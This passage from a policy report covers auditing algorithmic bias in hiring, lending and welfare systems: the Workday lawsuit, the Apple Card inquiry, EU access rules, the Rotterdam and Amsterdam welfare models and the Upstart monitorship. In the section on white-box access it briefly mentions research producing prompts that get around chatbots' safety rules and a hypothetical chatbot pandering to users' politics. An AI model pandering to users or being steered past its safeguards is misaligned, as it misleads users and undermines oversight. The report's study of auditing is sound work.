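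Workday also argues, less convincingly, that members of the collective reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled the challenged features and nearly 500 that had not. But most applications fail anyway, so if a biased screener cut someone's chance of an offer from 8% to 4%, their chance of failure would rise only from 92% to 96%. People are also more likely to join the lawsuit if they were unsuccessful everywhere. A useful comparison would include successful applicants and examine whether the gap in success rates between older and younger applicants was larger at employers that used the features.

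### A regulator that examined the decisions

Regulators can sometimes obtain this kind of data without a class action. In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that Apple Card had given him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Other couples reported similar differences. The New York State Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks in the state, opened an inquiry into Goldman Sachs, the card's issuer.

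For its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (March 2021), the department interviewed witnesses, reviewed thousands of pages of records and analysed the bank's lending data for nearly 400,000 New York applicants. It found no unlawful discrimination against women, because men and women with similar credit characteristics generally got similar results.

The department also examined the records of people who had complained. The bank could attribute their results to differences in factors such as credit scores, debts and payment history. Lenders assess each person's own credit history, though many couples had assumed that sharing their finances would give them the same credit limit. Comparing a husband with his wife is therefore not a paired test, even if they share a bank account.

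Outsiders could not have reached this conclusion from the complaints because they didn't know how many couples had received similar limits and couldn't see the information behind each decision. Access to a company's records can therefore clear it as well as incriminate it. The department still criticised the bank's customer service and its failure to explain decisions clearly.

The finding depends on which differences between applicants count as legitimate. Accounting for credit scores can remove a gap in lending, even if past inequality helped cause the difference in scores. The department did not publish the applicants' records, so outsiders could not repeat its analysis with other assumptions.

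Hiring has no close equivalent to a bank supervisor. In the United States, the EEOC can investigate an employer after someone, including one of its own commissioners, files a charge. It can demand relevant evidence, and courts can enforce its subpoenas, so it could ask employers directly for the applicant records that Workday did not have to produce.

The EEOC's case against iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, shows how an outsider's test can lead to such an investigation. An applicant submitted two applications that were identical except for the date of birth, and got an interview only with the later birth date. The EEOC alleged that the company had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and that it had turned away more than 200 qualified applicants. The company denied wrongdoing and settled for $365,000 in 2023. The test worked because the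 alleged rule rejected everyone above the age cutoffs. A single pair of applications would rarely reveal a screener that slightly lowered older applicants' scores.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Federal agencies have since largely withdrawn from disparate-impact cases, which challenge neutral practices with unequal results. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give these cases low priority (Executive Order 14281). That September, the Associated Press reported that the EEOC would close pending complaints based only on disparate impact by the end of the month. The people who had filed them could still sue on their own. The EEOC can still pursue cases of intentional discrimination like iTutorGroup's.

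The EEOC had previously filed a brief backing Mobley's claims against Workday, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* notes that the order does not affect private lawsuits, and predicts fewer federal investigations but more private and state cases.

Private plaintiffs may not be able to replace a federal investigator. They have to survive motions to dismiss before they get much evidence, and may then have to seek records from hundreds of employers. State agencies may have their own investigative powers, but these usually cover only employers or applicants connected to their state.

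The retreat could also affect what records exist, because the EEOC's proposals include dropping record-keeping duties under its 1978 guidelines. CDF Labor Law notes that if an employer fails to keep data on adverse impact, an agency or plaintiff may be able to infer that adverse impact occurred. Without such duties, employers would have less reason to record applicants' race and sex, and courts couldn't later obtain information that nobody collected.

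Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that since October 2026 employers in Connecticut can't defend themselves against a discrimination claim by saying that they used an automated tool. The state's civil rights commission may consider evidence of bias testing, but doesn't have to accept it as a defence. This partly offsets the incentive to keep tests private, because an employer that wants credit for testing must disclose some results.

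### What the EU will require of vendors

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 requires vendors to produce evidence before anyone sues. It classifies AI systems for filtering job applications or evaluating candidates as high-risk, with an exception for some minor tasks. The exception does not cover systems that profile people, so it is unlikely to apply to most résumé-screening systems.

A vendor of a high-risk system must examine its training and test data for likely biases, and may process sensitive data such as ethnicity when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct them. Its technical documentation must describe how it measured potentially discriminatory effects and include signed test reports. This documentation gives authorities, but not the public, what this report calls outside-the-box access.

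Vendors of hiring systems assess their own compliance and don't need approval from an independent auditor. The Act also sets no maximum gap between groups, such as the one the four-fifths rule implies. A vendor could therefore choose a favourable test or pool its results across jobs, and an authority might not notice unless it read the documentation closely.

National market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act, can demand the documentation and the data used to train and test a system. They can get the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and tests based on the data and documentation have been exhausted or proved insufficient. Bodies that protect equality rights can also request the documentation. If it doesn't show whether discrimination occurred, they can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test of the system.

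The restriction on source code protects trade secrets and may not hinder investigators much, because code alone often reveals less about bias than data on who passed and who didn't. A bigger limitation is that the specific right to data covers what the vendor used in development, while employers often hold the results of real hiring decisions. Employers must monitor high-risk systems and keep the logs under their control for at least six months, but those logs need not record each applicant's demographic group.

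No one can yet judge how well these powers work, because the EU has postponed the duties for hiring systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt until their design changes significantly, so a vendor that keeps selling an old screener could avoid the requirements longer than one that improves it.

### Could the law give researchers access?

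Neither a lawsuit nor the AI Act gives independent researchers a right to study a vendor's records. The EU's Digital Services Act gives them such a right for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Bommasani and colleagues suggest similar access to the records of companies that sell hiring systems.

Under the Act, researchers apply to a national regulator, which checks that they are independent of commercial interests, can protect the data, and need it to study risks to society in the EU, including discrimination. If the regulator approves, it orders the platform to provide the data. The platform can ask for changes to protect security or trade secrets, but the regulator decides. The platform can't end the study on its own, as pymetrics could have done. Researchers must publish their results free of charge.

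Researchers could not apply for non-public data until 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect, almost three years after the Act did. They gained a separate right to public data earlier, but platforms have often made it hard to use. In October 2025 the European Commission issued preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had imposed burdensome procedures on researchers and often left them with incomplete or unreliable data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for several violations, including obstructing researchers' access to public data.

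Legal access also doesn't guarantee accurate data, so a researcher studying hiring would need to check the vendor's records, for example by comparing a sample with the employers' own files.

The Act covers LinkedIn, so researchers might use the Act to study how the site recommends jobs to different groups. It does not cover a company like Workday merely because large employers use its software. A law for hiring vendors would need a different threshold, such as the number of applicants a tool assesses each year, because a tool that screens millions of people may have relatively few employers as customers.

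Vendors could reasonably object that job applications contain private information and that the records might reveal trade secrets. Researchers could analyse the data on a secure computer and take away only group totals, leaving out very small groups. Vendors might also respond by no longer asking applicants about race or sex. To prevent this, the law would have to require vendors or employers to offer applicants a voluntary questionnaire about both and keep the answers from recruiters.

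The law would also have to cover employers. If it gave researchers only data the vendor controls, contracts like Workday's could prevent them from getting most applicant records. Researchers would need the employer's records of who advanced, linked to the vendor's scores and to each applicant's group. With these, they could calculate impact ratios for each job and see whether a disparity began with the software or with the recruiter.

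## What would access to weights, code and development records add?

Access to a system's weights, code and development records can help an auditor learn why it treats groups differently and whether its developer could have built a fairer one. An auditor can't answer either question with queries alone. Outsiders who have had such access have often learned more about bias from training data and records of past decisions than from the weights. Even with full access, someone still has to decide what counts as fair.

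### The argument that queries are not enough

Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit needs both white-box and outside-the-box access, though even these may not be enough. Their paper reviews other researchers' work and reports no new experiments. Its support for the argument is uneven on bias.

An auditor who has the weights can search for rare failures by calculating how a small change to any part of an input would alter the output. The cited research shows that this works well on image classifiers and has produced prompts that get around chatbots' safety rules. Such searches might also find the unusual résumés on which a screener penalises women, but that is an extrapolation.

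Casper and colleagues also argue that access to a model's internals helps auditors trace causes. They imagine testing whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. If a simple classifier can't predict from the model's activations whether a user is liberal or conservative, the model is probably not adapting to the user's politics. This result would be stronger evidence against pandering than a set of harmless answers.

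This test would rarely clear a résumé screener. Gaebler and colleagues found that applications reveal race and gender even without names, so a screener's activations probably contain that information too, but this would not show that the screener uses it. Altering the activations is more informative, and Karvonen and Marks (2025) shrank a racial gap by doing so. Bone and colleagues (2026) also needed intermediate versions of a model to trace its age bias to one stage of training.

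The case for records is stronger. Researchers have found hateful and abusive material in widely used training sets by examining the data directly, and in 2026 pymetrics's records showed adverse impact in individual jobs that pooled figures had hidden. Neither finding required the weights. *P2NIA* (2025) shows that an auditor who doesn't know the mix of people a platform serves can get a biased estimate from queries.

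### What journalists learned from Rotterdam's files

Between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam used a model to predict which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients might be breaking the rules. The model combined 500 decision trees into a score from 0 to 1, and the city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring people each year. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and published its analysis in 2023.

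| Item | What it revealed | Could queries have revealed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | A script to test for bias by gender, age, district and relationship status, which the city confirmed it had not used | No |
| List of inputs | 315 inputs, including about 20 on language and some based on caseworkers' opinions | No |
| Internal evaluations | The model was only 50% more accurate than choosing people at random | Only if the auditor knew who had broken the rules |
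| Model file | Changing only the recorded gender made women 1.25 times as likely as men to be flagged | Yes, with enough queries and realistic profiles |
| Training data | 52 people were under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880 | No |

The model file mainly let the journalists run unlimited queries. They made two copies of the training data, changed everyone to a man in one and to a woman in the other, and scored both. This is a paired test, which they could have run through an API if the city had offered one. But they would still have needed the list of inputs to know what to send, and the source code to avoid creating impossible people, such as a parent with no children. The code and data contained more than 130 dependencies of this kind between inputs.

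The paired test also showed that comparing average scores understated the effect of gender. Women scored 0.01 higher than men on average, but changing only gender produced a difference of almost 0.02. Other traits that differed between men and women had offset part of the effect.

The training data also helped explain why younger people got higher scores. Age was by far the most important input, but the data included just 52 examples of people under 27. Queries would have revealed the higher scores, but not how few examples they were based on.

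Rotterdam did not disclose which people in the training data had broken the rules, so the journalists couldn't compare error rates between groups or tell whether young people really broke the rules more often.

Getting the files took the journalists nearly two years. They sent requests to dozens of cities, and only Rotterdam provided its model. The city refused to release the training data on privacy grounds, then accidentally included it in the source code of some charts. The Markup's *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (2023) points out that the public did not get a full picture of the model until six years after its deployment. By then the city had suspended the model, after its own checks found bias it could not remove.

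### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair system

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a system to select welfare applications for investigation, a job its caseworkers then did by hand. The city chose a type of model whose predictions are relatively easy to explain. The model used 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets, and left out gender, nationality and age.

Leaving out nationality did not prevent bias. When the city tested the model on recent applications, it wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones, according to Lighthouse Reports. The city then reweighted the training data, giving less weight to non-Western applicants whose cases had deserved investigation and more weight to those whose cases had not. It did the reverse for Western applicants. After retraining, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of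 the two groups.

The city then tried the model on live applications in 2023, and the bias reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also selected more people for investigation than the city had intended, and was no better than caseworkers at choosing them. The city stopped the pilot that November, after spending roughly €500,000, as the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports.

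Lighthouse Reports attributed the extra investigations to a threshold that was probably too low, but could not readily explain the reversal. Chance may have contributed, because the pilot covered only about 1,600 applications. Suppose half were from women, and the model wrongly flagged 22% of the women and 18% of the men. Women would then be 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, but the difference would barely be statistically significant.

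The city had full access to its own model throughout, but could not learn from that access how the model would perform on people who had not yet applied. Outside scrutiny found that reweighting had widened the gap in wrongful flags between full-time parents and other applicants, a gap the city had not checked.

### What full access could not settle

Amsterdam still had to decide which measure of fairness to use. Lighthouse Reports calculated several for the original model:

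| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those who did not need investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures are worse for non-Dutch applicants, and the last is worse for Dutch ones. The city chose the second to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. Reweighting nearly closed that gap but widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong. An imperfect model generally can't equalise all the measures when the groups differ in the share of people who need investigation. But Lighthouse Reports goes too far in stating that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another, since a more accurate model could improve several at once.

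It is also uncertain whether the groups really differed. The figures in the table imply that city staff had judged 60% of the non-Dutch applications and 47% of the Dutch ones worth investigating. If staff were more suspicious of non-Dutch applicants, some of the model's flags were counted as correct only because staff had misjudged the application, and every measure except the first would be distorted. The city admitted that these judgements were subjective. It could have checked them by asking several investigators to review the same applications independently, with nationality hidden.

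The files also don't show what happens to people after the model flags them. Amsterdam's investigators could ask for bank statements, summon applicants to a meeting or visit their homes. Two groups could have the same rate of wrongful flags while one received most of the home visits. An auditor would need the investigators' records, or interviews with the people they investigated, to find out.

Finding bias in a model also does not show that people would be fairer. Amsterdam's own analysis had found that its caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, and the city returned to relying on the caseworkers when it ended the pilot.

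### Could another model do the job with less disparity?

A company can lose a disparate-impact case under US law even when its system serves a real business need, if a less discriminatory alternative would serve that need as well. A system's outputs show how large its disparity is, but not whether such an alternative exists. Finding out usually requires training other models.

In *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), Black, Koepke and Kim argue that an equally accurate but less discriminatory model "almost always exists". Many models can be equally accurate overall while making different mistakes about different people, and some will have smaller gaps between groups. On this view, a company can't call its model necessary if a reasonable effort would have found a less discriminatory one that was just as accurate.

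Developers can often narrow a gap in selection rates without adding wrong decisions. The invented screener from earlier had 100 applicants in each group, of whom 50 in group A and 30 in group B were qualified. It made 20 wrong decisions and had a 16-point gap in selection rates. A rule that passed all 80 qualified people, plus 20 unqualified people from group B, would also make 20 wrong decisions, but it would pass 50 people from each group, so the gap would be zero.

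Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists unless the original model is very accurate. This refutes the argument that a less accurate model's disparity is unavoidable, but it does not provide a usable replacement. Nobody could apply the rule above without already knowing who was qualified, and passing unqualified people from only one group could itself be unlawful.

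Laufer and colleagues also tested a practical search on a standard dataset for predicting whether people earn more than $50,000. They retrained the same kind of model up to 100 times on random samples of the training data, chose the version with the smallest gap on a second set of data, and measured its performance on a third. With a random forest, which combines many decision trees, the search reduced the gap by about one percentage point and slightly improved predictions. With logistic regression, a simpler statistical method, it reduced the gap by 1.7 points but made predictions worse. On a smaller set of German credit records, the search did not clearly reduce the gap.

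The third set of data is essential because a model could memorise the right answers for past applicants and then accept everyone new. It would have perfect accuracy on the old data and no gap on the new data, but no employer could use it. Laufer and colleagues therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm by how it can reasonably be expected to perform on future applicants.

Outsiders carried out a search of this kind on the model used by the lending platform Upstart. In 2020 Upstart agreed with two advocacy groups to let the law firm Relman Colfax monitor the model. The firm and its technical partners had access to the model and its data, and published four reports. The last, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), describes lower approval rates for Black applicants and an alternative model that would probably have reduced the disparity while meeting Upstart's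 needs.

The monitor, Relman Colfax, found no evidence that any single input acted as a close stand-in for race, but could not rule out that the model combined several inputs into such a stand-in. Upstart updated its model before the monitor had finished, so the monitor recommended applying the same search to later versions instead of adopting that alternative.

Upstart accepted most of the recommendations but disagreed with the monitor about what counts as equal performance. Suppose the existing model is 80% accurate, with a margin of error of one percentage point, and an alternative with a smaller gap between groups is 79.5% accurate. The monitor would treat the alternative as potentially good enough, because the difference is within the margin of error. Upstart argued that accepting such alternatives would reduce accuracy unacceptably. The monitor conceded that a court might side with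 Upstart, but warned that companies would then rarely have to adopt an alternative. Access to the model could not settle this disagreement, which is about how much uncertainty the law should tolerate.

Most people who sue have far less access than this monitor. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes a cheaper way to show that an alternative exists. A plaintiff would train as few as seven small models and use them to estimate the best accuracy a large model could achieve at each size of gap. If the company's model fell well short of that estimate, better alternatives would probably exist. The method doesn't require the company's model, but it requires test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the model's size and how much data it was trained on. Cen and colleagues have tested it only on synthetic data.

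### Objections to deeper access

Companies worry that auditors will leak trade secrets, and a stolen model could also help people misuse it. Casper and colleagues suggest three kinds of protection:

- Auditors could use a special API that runs their tests on the model's internals without letting them copy the weights. They could develop the tests on a mock model first.
- They could work in a secure room at the company, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities.
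- Contracts and laws could impose confidentiality and bar conflicts of interest, as they do for financial auditors.

None of these ways of giving auditors access is completely secure. For example, an auditor could reconstruct the weights from some combinations of internal values, so someone would have to settle disputes over what the API may return. But the company's own employees pose a similar risk, and competitors regularly try to hire them. Auditors who work on-site must also confirm that the model they are given is the one customers use. Cryptographic proofs may eventually make this easier.

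Another objection is that the most intrusive access may not be the most useful. While lobbying over the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to check a system's performance than reading its source code. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. Google's claim has some merit when the concern is bias, since Rotterdam's code showed that the city had neglected a test but not what the test would have found. But it does not justify withholding training data or records of decisions.

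Those records contain personal information, so privacy is a more serious obstacle. Amsterdam could not legally give journalists its applicants' records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and returned only totals for each group. The journalists had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results. An independent body could reduce the need for trust by supervising the calculations.

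Totals may be enough to measure a gap. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of models that predicted reoffending and health insurance coverage, adding random noise to the totals to protect individuals. For 1,000 people, the results stayed reliable even when the noise typically changed each count by about two.

Individual records could mislead an auditor more than a table of totals would if the company shared too few of them. In one simulation, a quarter of samples of 500 people pointed to bias against the wrong group. Removing one important input before querying the model could also mislead the auditor. A company could therefore appear cooperative by sharing a few detailed records, yet leave the auditor worse informed. But totals can't explain a gap or help anyone train an alternative.

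Deep audits are also slow and expensive. Lighthouse Reports spent eight months testing Amsterdam's system, even with the city's help, and the Upstart monitorship lasted more than three years. Regulators could limit the cost by asking first for totals for each job or decision, and then for training data and the model only where the totals show a gap that needs explaining.

Finally, methods for reading a model's internals are still immature. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have thoroughly explained how models perform tasks only when the tasks are simple, and that explaining whole systems remains an open problem. An auditor who looks for a representation of race and finds none may have used the wrong method. For now, these methods are better for investigating what causes a measured disparity than for certifying that a system has no disparities.
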